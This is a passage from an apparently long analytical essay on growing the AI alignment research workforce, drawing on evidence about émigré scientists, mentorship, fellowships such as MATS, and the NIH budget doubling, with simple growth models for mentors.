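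Both percentages are uncertain. When Moser and colleagues allowed each class to continue its earlier trend, the estimates became much less precise, and those based on the dismissed chemists' fields also fell. We also can't credit the whole increase to 26 people, because many younger chemists fled Germany at the same time, and those who patented in America worked in the same fields as the professors.

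American inventors already working in the émigrés' fields did not become more productive and, if anything, became slightly less likely to patent. The increase came from people new to those fields. About 58 more inventors entered each class every year than expected from the comparison, 35% more than the usual number. Three-quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes, so most had not moved from another branch of chemistry.

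Some of the growth came through collaborators. The 47 people who patented jointly with an émigré had 8 patents between them before 1933 and 568 afterwards, most of which did not name an émigré. The collaborators' patenting rose most sharply after 1940, and the wider effect on American invention did not peak until the 1950s and early 1960s.

### Why the two cases differ

In both studies, established researchers gained nothing from the influx of émigrés. Borjas and Doran counted only papers by the émigrés and by Americans who had published before 1990, which left out Americans who entered mathematics later. In chemistry, Moser and colleagues found that later entrants produced the growth. If they had counted only established inventors, they would have concluded that the émigrés did nothing for American invention.

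However, the study probably didn't miss a similar wave of new entrants to mathematics. Unemployment among new American mathematics PhDs reached 12% in 1991, and the chance of getting a post at a research university fell sharply. Someone inspired by a Soviet professor would have had trouble finding paid work in the subject.

The chemists and their followers had more places to work. Arnold Weissberger, who had failed to find a university post in Britain, joined Kodak in Rochester and patented there. Patents also don't compete for space as journal articles do, since granting one inventor a patent on a new compound doesn't prevent another inventor from patenting a different one. The émigrés also arrived in fields where Americans had been relatively inactive. Before 1933, American inventors took out 149 patents a year in the average émigré class and 218 in the average comparison class.

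Newcomers probably add the most when they bring knowledge that a field lacks and the field has jobs for the people who follow them. Soviet mathematicians brought new knowledge, but they entered a job market that barely grew.

### Output per researcher can fall as a field grows

Even a field with plenty of jobs may get less from each extra researcher as people solve the easier problems. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by dividing a technology's rate of improvement by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by the time of the study it took more than 18 times as many researchers to maintain that pace. Bloom and his colleagues also estimated that output per researcher halves about every 13 years across the American economy.

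These numbers depend heavily on what counts as an equal amount of output. Bloom and his co-authors count each doubling as equal, so going from two thousand transistors to four thousand counts the same as going from two million to four million. Someone who counted the number of transistors added would find that researchers had become enormously more productive. For the whole economy, Bloom and his co-authors used total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that remains after accounting for increases in workers and machines. Alexey Guzey and co-authors have objected that this is a poor measure of innovation, because many things besides research affect it.

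Ekerdt and Wu argue that as research expands, it draws in people with less aptitude for it, so output per head would fall even if ideas were no harder to find. A field can reduce this effect by selecting carefully, but it can't reverse a decline caused by running out of easy problems.

Alignment research has no agreed measure of output, so we can't repeat the calculation for it. As a rough guide, research productivity in the economy halves every 13 years, which is a fall of about 5% a year. If alignment lost productivity at the same rate, and its headcount grew by 21% a year (McAleese's lower estimate), total progress would still rise by about 15% a year. Alignment might lose productivity faster, because a field that doubles in three or four years gets through its easy problems sooner. But alignment is also young and may still have many easy problems left.

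### Scientists who change fields

The Soviet mathematicians and German chemists mostly kept working in their own specialties, but many of the experienced scientists sought for alignment research would have to change theirs. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill et al., *Nature*, 2025) studied such moves by comparing the journals cited in each of millions of papers with the journals its authors had cited in their recent work. Of the papers where the two sets were most alike, 7.4% were among the most-cited 5% for their field and year, compared with 2.2% of the papers where they differed most.

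At those rates, a paper by a scientist who stayed close to their usual work was more than three times as likely to be highly cited as one by a scientist who had moved far from it. This penalty for moving appeared in nearly every field and had grown over five decades. It also appeared when outside events prompted the move. Among scientists who turned to COVID-19 in 2020, those who had moved furthest from their earlier work had less impact.

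An anonymous reviewer argued in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) that an earlier version of the study had not explored the benefits of changing direction enough. The reviewer also questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance, and suggested that the rewards for a move might come later. Hill and co-authors compare each paper with its authors' recent work, so a scientist who stays in the new field soon stops counting as someone who has moved. For alignment, the penalty is therefore better evidence about the first few papers after a move than about the next 20 years.

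The penalty should also vary a lot between newcomers. A machine-learning researcher who takes up interpretability keeps most of the same methods and reads many of the same papers. The Yale and MIT economists whom UK AISI funded are moving further from their own field, although they may bring ideas that nobody in alignment would have had. A funder can't use an average over millions of papers to predict whether a particular economist will be an exception.

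### What a research fellowship adds

Most people who enter alignment through a fellowship are earlier in their careers, and the best comparison for them may be the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) fellowships for recent PhD graduates. Jacob and Lefgren, in *The Impact of NIH Postdoctoral Training Grants on Scientific Productivity* (2011), compared applicants who scored just above or below the funding cutoff. These groups should be almost equally able, so any later difference should come from the fellowship. Fellows published about 20% more over the next five years, or roughly one extra paper each.

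Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023) argue in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* that this method doesn't suit the programme. After outside reviewers score the applications, NIH staff weigh the best ones against their institute's priorities, and sometimes pass over an application for one with a worse score. Near the funding line, the applicants who get money may therefore differ from those who don't in ways the scores don't capture.

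Heggeness and colleagues instead matched each fellow with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores and backgrounds. Among people who applied between 1996 and 2008, a fellowship raised the chance of later winning a major independent NIH grant by 2.6 to 4.6 percentage points. At that rate, the NIH has to fund 22 to 38 fellows for one more scientist to win such a grant. One fellowship cost about $49,000 in 2008, so each additional grant-winner cost at least $1 million. However, matching can't adjust for differences between applicants that don't show up in their applications.

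The training may have been good despite these modest effects. Many unsuccessful applicants took a similar job on a senior scientist's grant or found money elsewhere, so the studies compare the fellowship with other training more than with none. A place on an alignment fellowship could make a much larger difference, because someone who is turned down may go back to a job unrelated to the field, although they can also apply to about 20 other fellowships.

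### What happened to MATS fellows

MATS reported in the same call for applicants that it had trained 446 fellows in four years. About 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded organisations or companies in the field. These are good results for any training programme, but they cover more than technical alignment because MATS also trains people in governance and security.

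The number of people MATS added to the field depends on what the fellows would have done otherwise, so the 80% figure alone doesn't measure it. MATS added about 220 people if 30% of the fellows would have entered the field anyway, but only about 45 if 70% would have. The higher share is plausible because MATS selects people who already know the field and want to work in it.

Those totals also assume that alumni don't take jobs that other people would have filled. If an employer has one post and two good candidates, training one of them changes who gets the post but not how many people work there, so the field gains only the difference between the two candidates' work. That difference could still be large in a field where a few people do much of the important work, but counting employed alumni doesn't measure it.

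Counting the fellows' papers raises similar problems. The 446 fellows have produced about one paper for every three of them, mostly with mentors who would have published something anyway. A mentor who spends a summer on a fellow's project may write one fewer paper of their own. Measuring the net gain would require comparing mentors' output in years with and without fellows, and comparing fellows with similar people who didn't take part.

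Alumni who founded organisations are probably the strongest evidence for MATS. Marius Hobbhahn, a former fellow who runs Apollo Research, has said that it almost certainly would not exist without the programme. He has since become a MATS mentor, so he is not neutral, but as Apollo's founder he is better placed than most people to know. Founders also create jobs, which reduces the risk that other alumni merely displace one another. If 10% of the 446 have co-founded something, that is about 45 people, and a few of their organisations could account for most of the programme's value.

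A lottery would give a much better answer. Suppose that over several rounds MATS identified 200 applicants it could not rank against each other and admitted 100 of them at random. If 80% of those admitted were working in the field two years later, compared with 60% of the other 100, the difference would be more than three times its standard error and would rarely arise by chance. Independent researchers could also rate work from both groups without knowing who had been a fellow. But 200 people would be far too few to measure the effect on rare outcomes, such as founding an important organisation or starting a new line of research, which matter most because output is so skewed.

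### Which case does alignment resemble?

Alignment has much more room to grow than American mathematics had in 1992. McAleese and Kidd both estimate that AI safety research is growing by more than 20% a year, whereas mathematics faculties grew by 2% in four years. The main machine-learning conferences accept far more papers than they used to, and researchers can post their work online without waiting for a journal. In these respects, alignment is closer to the chemists' case.

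For someone finishing a fellowship, though, the job market can still feel like the one in mathematics in the 1990s. Applications from would-be fellows were growing much faster than the number of people doing research. As long as that continues, many of those hired will take places that other capable applicants could have filled. Borjas and Doran point out that a field's leaders can also absorb only so much new work, so good papers may go unread when many more appear.

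The émigré professors also differed from most alignment fellows. They were 45 years old on average and brought expertise that American chemistry lacked. Most fellows are more like the American inventors who followed the professors. The chemistry study is therefore stronger evidence for recruiting established scientists who have expertise the field lacks, and for paying people to join them, than for admitting more beginners to existing projects.

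American patenting in the émigrés' fields took some 20 years to peak, and much of the gain came from people who had never patented anything before the professors arrived. A funder who expects the most important alignment problems to need answers within five years should not count on an increase close to 31% in that time.

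## How much do mentors matter, and how fast can a field make more of them?

The German chemists who fled to America in the 1930s helped start a new generation of inventors there. They and their colleagues in other sciences also left students behind in Germany, and those students' later careers are some of the best evidence on how much a beginner loses when a good mentor leaves.

### Students who lost their professors

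In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger followed the 690 people who earned a mathematics PhD at a German university between 1923 and 1938. In 1933 and 1934 the Nazi government dismissed 41 (18%) of the country's 224 mathematics professors. Those 41 had written 47% of the profession's recent work, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians and Berlin 5 of 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost none.

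Waldinger compared how students' results changed after 1933 in departments that lost professors with how they changed in departments that lost none. Able students usually choose strong departments, so simply comparing departments would have mixed the effect of good teaching with the effect of good students. He measured a department's quality by the average number of citations to its professors' papers from 1925 to 1932.

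| Outcome for the student | Average | Effect of raising faculty quality by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Received any citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11 | +6.3 |

Each effect is very large, at a little over half of the average. Selection could still explain a small part of these effects. German students changed university about once on average, so some of the best may have left the damaged departments after 1933. The study also doesn't separate the effect of teaching from that of other help, since a professor who had fled to Turkey or the United States could no longer supervise a student's thesis or recommend the student for a job.

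Waldinger also tried to separate the effect of professors' quality from the effect of their number. He could do this because some departments lost professors who were less cited than their colleagues, so average quality rose while staff numbers fell. He told Times Higher Education that a higher ratio of students to staff could not by itself explain the damage, and concluded that countries should build large PhD programmes at a few excellent universities. The equivalent for alignment would be to give the best mentors more fellows.

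That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because Waldinger's ratio included every mathematics student in a department. Only about 8% of them took a PhD, and most of the rest became schoolteachers. A department can have crowded lectures and still give each doctoral student plenty of attention. The study is strong evidence that good mentors matter, but it doesn't tell us much about how many people each can supervise.

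### Colleagues and collaborators

The same dismissals did much less harm to established scientists. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, studied the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts. He found no evidence that they became less productive when colleagues in their own department left, even when those colleagues were outstanding.

In a 2008 draft of the study, Waldinger estimated that losing a co-author of average quality, by contrast, made a scientist 12.5% less productive in physics and 16.5% less productive in chemistry. The loss affected only people who had written something with the dismissed scientist in the previous four years. Students were more vulnerable than professors, and another version of *Peer Effects in Science* suggests this was because students did not yet belong to a professional network outside their own university.

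In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) found a similar effect in American medicine. They identified 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57, and compared their co-authors with similar co-authors of eminent scientists who lived. After a death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

That loss is small for each person, but the average star had 47 co-authors on medical faculties. If all 47 were equally productive, their combined loss would equal the whole output of two to four of them, in addition to the loss of the star's own work. Co-authors who worked on topics closest to the star's lost the most. Those whose stars were well connected to funding bodies lost no more than the rest, so Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the stars had mainly supplied ideas.

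Azoulay and colleagues warn that they measured effects on faculty colleagues, not on people still in training. Co-authors who had once been the star's trainees lost no more than the others. So a mentor may matter a great deal while someone is learning to do research, but no more than any other good collaborator once that person has a laboratory.

A field can grow after a star scientist dies, even if the star's collaborators produce less. Discover's *The Death of a Prominent Scientist Can Actually Help Their Field* describes later work by Azoulay which found that collaborators published about 20% fewer papers after a star's death. The number of papers in the star's field rose by about 5% because outsiders moved in. An established field has outsiders with their own training and funding, but a young field with few senior people might not be able to replace a star so easily.

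### Do good mentors train good researchers or choose them?

Sudden deaths and mass dismissals are rare, so most research on mentors compares people who had different ones. Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi compared the trainees of scientists who later won prizes with the trainees of otherwise similar scientists. Uzzi told Chemistry World that the future prizewinners' trainees were two to four times as likely to have a "superstar career", which meant winning a prize, joining the US National Academy of Sciences and ranking in the top quarter of the field by citations. He said they were also much more likely to achieve each of the three separately.

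The mentors had not yet won their prizes, so the prizes can't have attracted the trainees. But people in a field often know who is doing exciting work years before a prize committee does, and ambitious students act on that knowledge. Matching mentors on their publication records doesn't remove this selection. Waldinger's results make it likely that some of the difference comes from training, but the effect of training is probably well below a factor of two to four. The comparison was between mentors, not group sizes, so it doesn't show how many people a fellowship should assign to each mentor.

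In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) used an academic family tree of mathematicians to count how many students each one trained and how many those students trained in turn. The students of mathematicians who trained few people went on to train 37% more people than expected. For mathematicians who trained many, students from the first third of their careers trained 29% more people than expected, and students from the last third trained 31% fewer.

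A correlation is too weak to support Amaral's conclusion, reported by Northwestern University, that mathematicians should not train graduate students late in their careers. The students keenest on academic careers may have preferred younger supervisors. Mentors in mathematics rarely put their names on a student's papers, so, as R&D World (2010) explains, a student's success doesn't directly improve the mentor's own record. This avoids one common problem, but students and mentors still choose each other.

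The result is still useful for a young field, where many mentors have only a few years of research experience. The students of early-career mathematicians did no worse than expected, which suggests that a mentor's inexperience is not a serious handicap.

Later mentors may also matter more than the first. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* examined 18,856 life scientists who had different mentors for their PhD and postdoctoral work. The postdoctoral mentor better predicted whether they went on to train others. Selection is a particular concern here, because lab heads can look at what applicants achieved as students before hiring them as postdocs.

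### Large and small groups

The most direct evidence on mentees per mentor comes from *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025). An earlier version, *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022), describes the method. It defines a mentee's group as everyone who graduated under the same mentor within five years before or after them. For each graduation year, it calls the largest quarter of groups big and the smallest quarter small. It counts a mentee as having "survived" if they supervised at least one person within 25 years, so the survival rate is the share of mentees who become mentors.

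In 1990, according to Physics World, 61% of physicists from small groups survived in academia, compared with 33% from big ones. Slashdot reported that the published version of the study covers 1.5 million scientists in chemistry, physics and neuroscience, and that survival was 38 to 48% lower in big groups between the 1980s and 1995.

Among researchers who did not drop out, those from big groups trained more people, received more citations each year and appeared more often among the top 5% of their field than those from small groups. Xing and colleagues interpret this as a long-term advantage of training in a big group, which comes with a higher risk of dropping out.

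Big groups could produce the same pattern by losing more of their weaker members, without training anyone better. Suppose ability follows the same normal distribution in both kinds of group, and the ablest 33% survive in big groups and the ablest 61% in small ones. Survivors would average 1.10 standard deviations above the mean in big groups and 0.63 in small ones, a gap of almost half a standard deviation, even if every mentor taught equally well. In the 2022 version, people from small groups received more citations on average when the count included those who dropped out.

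Xing and colleagues think the mentees dropped out because they got too little attention. In big groups, those who survived had written more papers with their mentor during training than those who dropped out. In small groups there was little difference. Survival was also lower under mentors who published a lot, who are presumably busier. These results held when Xing and colleagues compared mentees whose early publications and mentors' records were similar. However, a busy mentor may give the most time to the students who already look most promising, so the shared papers could be a sign of talent as well as a cause of success.

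Even if big groups cause people to drop out, a mentor with a big group can still produce more future mentors. At survival rates of 61% in small groups and 33% in big ones, a big group needs to be only 1.85 times as large as a small one to produce as many. A mentor with three trainees would produce 1.8 future mentors, and a mentor with nine would produce three. The downside falls on the six of those nine who drop out, and on whoever paid for their training. The right group size therefore depends on whether a funder is shorter of mentors or of money, and on what happens to the people who leave. In this study, a physicist who took a good research job in industry and never supervised a student counted as a dropout. In alignment, such a person might be doing exactly what the field needs.

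### How fast mentors can multiply

A field that trains its own mentors can't grow faster than its training allows. Suppose each mentor trains k newcomers a year, a share p of them become mentors after L years, and a share δ of all mentors leave each year. If M(t) is the number of mentors in year t, then

M(t+1) = (1 − δ)M(t) + pkM(t+1−L)

The first term is the mentors who stay. The second is the newcomers who began training L years earlier and are now ready to mentor. If the number of mentors grows at a steady rate r, so that M(t) is proportional to (1+r)^t, dividing through and rearranging gives

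(r + δ)(1 + r)^(L−1) = pk

If each mentor takes on two newcomers a year, a tenth of those newcomers become mentors four years later, and a tenth of mentors leave each year, the number of mentors grows by about 6.5% a year. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for alignment.

| Change from the base case | Growth in mentors per year |
|---|---|
| None (k = 2, p = 0.1, δ = 0.1, L = 4) | 6.5% |
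| Newcomers take ten years to become mentors | 4.0% |
| Newcomers take two years to become mentors | 8.4% |
| Half as many mentors leave | 10% |
| Twice as many newcomers become mentors | 16% |

Training people faster helps less than one might expect, because halving L makes each new mentor available two years sooner but doesn't produce any more of them. Doubling p produces twice as many, and so does doubling k, provided the larger groups don't lower p. If p fell as much as it did between small and big physics groups, doubling k would raise growth from 6.5% to only about 7.4%.

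McAleese's lower estimate of growth in technical AI safety was 21% a year. For mentors to keep up with that, pk would have to be about 0.55. With two newcomers per mentor, 27% of newcomers would have to become mentors within four years. If the number of mentors grows by only 6.5% a year and the number of researchers by 21%, the number of researchers per mentor doubles in about five and a half years.

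New money also takes time to have any effect. A field with 100 mentors on the base path will have 121 after three years, whatever it does now. If it doubles the number of newcomers today and p stays the same, it will have 149 mentors in the fourth year instead of 129.

*Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings* (Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue, 2013) reports that American engineering professors each train an average of 7.8 PhDs over a career. The paper calls this a "reproductive number", after the epidemiological term for how many people each infected person infects. If the number of professorships stays fixed, only one graduate in 7.8, or about 13%, can replace a professor. The number varies a lot between disciplines. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* puts the average from 2006 to 2021 at 2.5 in architectural engineering and 17.3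 in environmental engineering.

Discover objected that many PhD students don't want to be professors, so a number above one doesn't prove that universities train too many people. The same is true of alignment, which needs researchers who never supervise anybody. But the figure does show that engineering professors train far more people than universities can employ as professors, so both the number of posts and the graduates' ability limit p. A field with a similar surplus could get more mentors fairly quickly by creating senior jobs.

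In the base case, a mentor stays for ten years on average and trains 20 people, two of whom become mentors. If the number of mentoring posts stopped growing, only one of the 20 could become a mentor. The faster a field had been growing, the more people would miss out. At 16% growth, four of every 20 newcomers become mentors, and if growth stopped, three of those four would lose the career they had reason to expect.

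### The postwar boom in American physics

Physics went through such an adjustment around 1970. David Kaiser, a historian of science at MIT, describes it in *How the Hippies Saved Physics* (2011) and in several articles. Before the Second World War, American universities awarded fewer than 200 physics doctorates a year. Radar and the atomic bomb convinced the government that it needed a reserve of physicists. The yearly number rose to about 500 in the early 1950s and to more than 1,500 around 1970. Kaiser compares the boom to a speculative bubble, fed partly by misleading claims that the Soviet Union was training far more scientists.

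Kaiser compared lecture notes, examinations and textbooks to see how this growth affected the teaching of quantum mechanics. Before the war, teachers spent time on what the theory means, including the puzzle of what happens when someone measures a particle. After the war, teachers with large classes mostly dropped this material in favor of calculations, which are easier to teach to a crowd and to mark. Departments with small classes kept more of the older discussion. Both kinds of department were teaching in the same years, so a general change in taste can't be the whole explanation, although small departments may have differed in other ways too.

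As a result, few physicists took an interest in the foundations of quantum mechanics. In 1964 John Bell proved that the theory makes predictions that no theory of a certain common-sense kind can match, and hardly anyone responded for several years. John Clauser, who carried out the first experimental test with Stuart Freedman in 1972, had trouble finding a permanent academic job. In 2022 he shared the Nobel Prize for this work, which by then had become part of the basis for quantum cryptography.

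Physics kept advancing under mass training. The same decades produced the Standard Model, the theory of the known elementary particles, which required a great deal of difficult calculation. Large classes seem to have worked well for questions physicists already knew how to pose, but badly for questions whose importance was still unclear, and alignment has many of those.

The boom ended when the government cut military spending on research and universities stopped expanding. The American Institute of Physics' placement service registered 1,053 job seekers in 1971, and employers offered 53 jobs. The number of new doctorates fell by more than a third over the next decade. As classes shrank, textbooks again included questions about the meaning of quantum mechanics.

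The students who entered this job market had started their doctorates in the mid-1960s, when physicists were in demand. Alignment fellowships are much shorter, so the market is less likely to change before fellows finish. But someone who leaves a career in another field because of today's funding takes a similar risk.

### How alignment fellowships organise supervision

At MATS, applicants first choose broad tracks, such as empirical research or theory, and then apply to streams, each led by one or more mentors. The mentors' preferences determine which tests and interviews an applicant takes, and an offer normally names the mentor. So MATS can't admit the best applicants first and find supervisors for them afterwards. A strong applicant whose interests match no stream may not get in, and a mentor who finds no suitable applicant may leave a place unfilled.

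The supervision mentors promise is mostly a short weekly meeting. The MATS page for its founding and field-building track lists mentors who offer between 45 minutes every two weeks and two hours a week, usually with messages in between. These mentors help people start organisations, so research mentors may do more. At an hour a week, a fellow gets ten hours of meetings in a ten-week fellowship, and a mentor with four fellows is in meetings for a tenth of a 40-hour week.

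Mentoring involves more than meetings, which helps explain how there could be a shortage of mentors. Mentors also assess applicants, choose or approve projects, and read code and drafts, and they often keep supervising after the first stage ends. According to MATS, about 75% of fellows continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months, and extensions account for about 60% of the time fellows spend in the programme. MATS bases its decision about who continues on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the fellow's written plan and poster.

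MATS is also moving from two groups of fellows a year to three, starting with its first autumn programme in September 2026, and says the aim is to expand capacity. A third group makes it easier to use mentors who are too busy in summer, but it doesn't create new mentors. If a mentor took one new fellow in each group, and three-quarters of them stayed with that mentor for a nine-month extension, the mentor would be supervising about 2.3 fellows at a time, averaged over the year (0.6 in the first stage and 1.7 in the extension).

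Alignment can also recruit mentors it did not train. MATS has used more than 100 mentors since late 2021, many of whom work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In the growth model, outside recruits lower the effective rate at which mentors leave. If they add 10% to the number of mentors each year, growth in the base case rises from 6.5% to about 14%, and the increase begins immediately instead of four years later. Outside recruitment probably explains how applications from would-be mentors at MATS could more than double in a year, which no field could achieve by training people.

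However, many of these mentors already did alignment research at their companies and now do a little less of it to make time for mentoring. A company could also withdraw many mentors at once if it decided its staff were too busy to mentor outsiders, and fellows' projects may lean towards problems that the companies already find interesting.

Nobody has published the share of fellows who become mentors. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded an organisation or research team, which happens to match the share used in the base case. But not every founder supervises research, and some alumni become mentors without founding anything. The share is worth measuring because the model's results depend much more on it than on the length of training.

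Alignment can also raise p by lowering the standard for becoming a mentor. The mathematicians' family tree suggests that a mentor's youth alone does little harm. Xing and colleagues found that the mentees of more senior mentors had slightly better survival in chemistry and neuroscience, and slightly worse in physics. Waldinger's results give more reason to worry about a mentor's quality. A good researcher with three years' experience is probably worth having as a mentor, but a weak researcher could waste several newcomers' time.

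### Can courses, peers or managers take a mentor's place?

Courses can teach the parts of research that can be written down. A newcomer to interpretability can learn the standard techniques from a textbook and practise them on a small model. The physics boom suggests that courses are much worse at passing on skills that teachers can't easily explain or test. Kaiser's *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005) traces how physicists learned to use Feynman diagrams, a method of organising calculations about particles. The rules appeared in print in 1949, but most early users learned the method from someone who already used it, often at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Physicists who had little personal contact with these users took it up more slowly.

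Uzzi makes the same distinction. He told Kellogg Insight that the most valuable part of a mentor's knowledge is tacit knowledge, which the mentor can't fully put into words, and that people pass it on best in person. A mentor commenting on a failed experiment can show a newcomer which of ten possible explanations to check first. It is harder to establish whether that amounts to teaching research taste.

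Peers are a less convincing substitute for mentors. MATS gives its fellows a shared office, meals and housing, and they may well learn a lot from each other. But the professors who stayed in Germany did not suffer when their best colleagues left, which suggests that sharing a department with good scientists is not enough. Those professors were already trained, so beginners might benefit more. The co-author results suggest that peers help most when they work on the same project, so a fellowship that wanted its fellows to help each other more would do better to put two of them on one problem than to seat them together.

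Several part-time mentors may also be able to share the work of one full-time mentor. *A genealogical approach to academic success*, a study of more than 95,000 scientists, found that PhD students with more than one supervisor went on to train more students of their own. This may only be because well-connected students find it easier to attract a second supervisor. Still, the result gives some support to streams in which several researchers share a group of fellows. Fellows in these streams can also continue if one of the researchers leaves.

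The best case for substituting other people for mentors concerns managers. In *How Mentoring Networks Shape Early-Career Grant Success*, Setiono, Ho and Lambert (2026) asked American biomedical researchers who held early-career awards what they had gained from each of their mentors. Research mentors helped with papers and grants. Help with careers and morale more often came from other people, such as coaches and senior colleagues who recommended the researchers for opportunities. These are the researchers' own impressions, but they suggest that mentoring consists of several jobs that different people can do.

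Research managers at MATS already do some of these jobs, including giving feedback on research plans and advising on careers and job applications. If a manager could take over two of the three hours a week that a mentor would otherwise spend on each fellow, the mentor could take three times as many fellows in the same time. In the base case, growth in the number of mentors would rise from 6.5% to about 23% a year if p stayed the same, and to about 12% if p halved because each fellow saw less of the mentor.

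Either result would be a large improvement, and a good manager is probably easier to find than another experienced alignment researcher, although employers say that managers are scarce too. But the gain depends on how much of a mentor's time goes on work that someone else could do. Fellows rated the latest programme 9.4 out of 10 on average, but that rating doesn't show how much managers contributed. If mentors spend most of their time deciding which problem a fellow should work on and whether the results mean anything, a manager without research experience can save them only a little of it.

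## What happens when money arrives faster than people?

A funder can double its spending in a year, but training a mentor takes years. In one well-documented case, the US government doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research, between 1998 and 2003. The money brought in junior researchers faster than it created permanent jobs, and many of them could not find one when the growth stopped.

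### The NIH doubling

In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) studied the growth of the NIH's annual budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion as a warning for other sciences. After adjusting for the prices that biomedical laboratories pay, the budget grew by 66%, or about 11% a year.

*Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) reports that the size and speed of the increase in the NIH budget surprised scientists. By 2003 the NIH was awarding 47% more grants a year than before its budget doubled, and the average grant was 23% larger after inflation.

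Universities appoint professors slowly, so the professors who won these grants hired postdocs, who are researchers with PhDs in temporary jobs under a senior scientist. Ginther and Rosenbloom (2025) report in *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions* that many of the first new postdocs came from abroad, because American universities could not produce more PhDs quickly. The grants also paid for more PhD students, who took five or six years to finish and so mostly graduated as the doubling was ending or soon afterwards. American universities awarded about 8,500 life-science doctorates a year from 1998 to 2004, and about 12,000 in 2012. The share of new graduates with no definite job rose from 27.6% in 1998 to 37% in 2012, although the recession of 2007 to 2009 probably contributed.

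During the doubling, the number of postdocs in biology grew by 18% and the number of senior life-science faculty by 13%, a modest imbalance. The larger imbalance came later, when the extra students graduated and universities had stopped adding posts. American physics students had faced the same problem around 1970.

The NIH's budget grew by 3% in 2004 and not at all in 2007, while laboratories' costs kept rising. By 2007 the budget had fallen by 10.9% in real terms. It was still almost 50% larger than in 1998, but scientists had hired staff and started projects expecting more money.

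The table follows the grant known as the R01, which lets a scientist run a laboratory.

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals for new grants | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 | 20,651 |
| New grants awarded | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 | 3,961 |
| Success rate, new grants | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| Success rate on first submission | 18.7% | 17.0% | 7.9% | 8.4% |
| Success rate, renewals | 47.6% | 49.4% | 35.0% | 37.5% |

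Between 2003 and 2006 the number of new grants fell by a fifth, yet scientists sent in 18% more proposals. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a small model in which p is the chance that a proposal succeeds, V is the value of a grant and c is the cost of writing a proposal. One proposal is worth pV − c. A scientist who can use only one grant gains from a second proposal only if the first fails, so the second adds p(1−p)V − c.

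Suppose writing a proposal takes effort worth a tenth of a grant's value, V. A leading scientist with a 95% chance of success gains only 0.05V from a second proposal, which is less than the 0.1V of effort it takes. If funding cuts reduce that chance to 70%, a second proposal adds 0.21V and is well worth writing. Cuts therefore push the best scientists to spend more time writing proposals, and their colleagues to spend more time reviewing them.

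Scientists who were not yet established were in the weakest position. The success rate for applicants who had never held an NIH grant fell from 20.5% in 2003 to 14.7% in 2006. Experienced applicants saw a similar proportional fall, but they already had laboratories. The average age of scientists winning a first R01 rose from 35 in 1970 to almost 43 in 2005, a trend that the doubling neither caused nor reversed.

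The damage may have outlasted the cuts. From 2017 the number of R01 grants rose again, by 31%, while the number of biomedical postdocs fell by 7%. Ginther and Rosenbloom suggest that graduates had realised that a postdoc is valuable mainly for academic jobs, which were becoming scarcer. The pandemic also kept foreign researchers away, so we can't attribute the whole fall to disillusionment.

### What the extra money produced

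The number of papers from American biomedical laboratories grew steadily after 1999, as it had before, with no jump to match the increase in funding. Biomedicine's share of all American science papers did not rise between 1995 and 2005, even though its share of the basic research budget rose.

Most biomedical scientists nonetheless believe that the doubling produced a lot of new knowledge. Freeman and Van Reenen accept that this may be true, because nobody knows how many papers would have appeared without the doubling, and a count of papers is a poor measure of their quality. They conclude only that the NIH probably got less from the money than it would have from a slower increase.

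Hur and colleagues compared individual biomedical postdocs with postdocs in other fields, before and after the doubling began. The biomedical postdocs stayed in their posts about six months longer than the comparison predicts, but did not publish more papers each. Foreign postdocs with permanent residence in the United States were an exception, publishing 43.7% more. Chance could explain some of that gain, because the sample included only 492 of them and neither American citizens nor foreigners on temporary visas showed a similar increase.

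This study would have missed some of the benefits. If a field hires 18% more postdocs and each is as productive as before, its total output rises but output per person doesn't. The study was also early. One of the two later surveys took place in April 2001 and asked about papers from the previous five years, and almost half of that period came before the doubling.

Ginther and Rosenbloom's data from 2009 to 2022 suggest that postdocs add to a university's output. In biomedicine, an extra postdoc per professor was associated with about 0.6 more papers per professor, after allowing for research funding, the number of graduate students and lasting differences between universities. But a department with a promising project may both hire more postdocs and publish more, so the extra postdocs may not have caused all of the extra papers.

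The doubling therefore probably produced more research, but much less than 66% more.

### How much goes into higher pay

Some of the money may only have raised the price of research. Freeman and Van Reenen, citing a 1998 paper by the economist Austan Goolsbee, say that extra funding goes into scientists' wages in the short run when the number of scientists can't rise quickly. How much goes into wages depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage rise in the number of researchers when pay rises by 1%.

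If all the money goes on salaries, spending is pay multiplied by the number of researchers. With an elasticity of ε, multiplying spending by s multiplies the number of researchers by s^(ε/(1+ε)), and pay rises to use up the rest. When spending doubles, the results are:

| Elasticity of supply | Rise in researchers | Rise in pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% |
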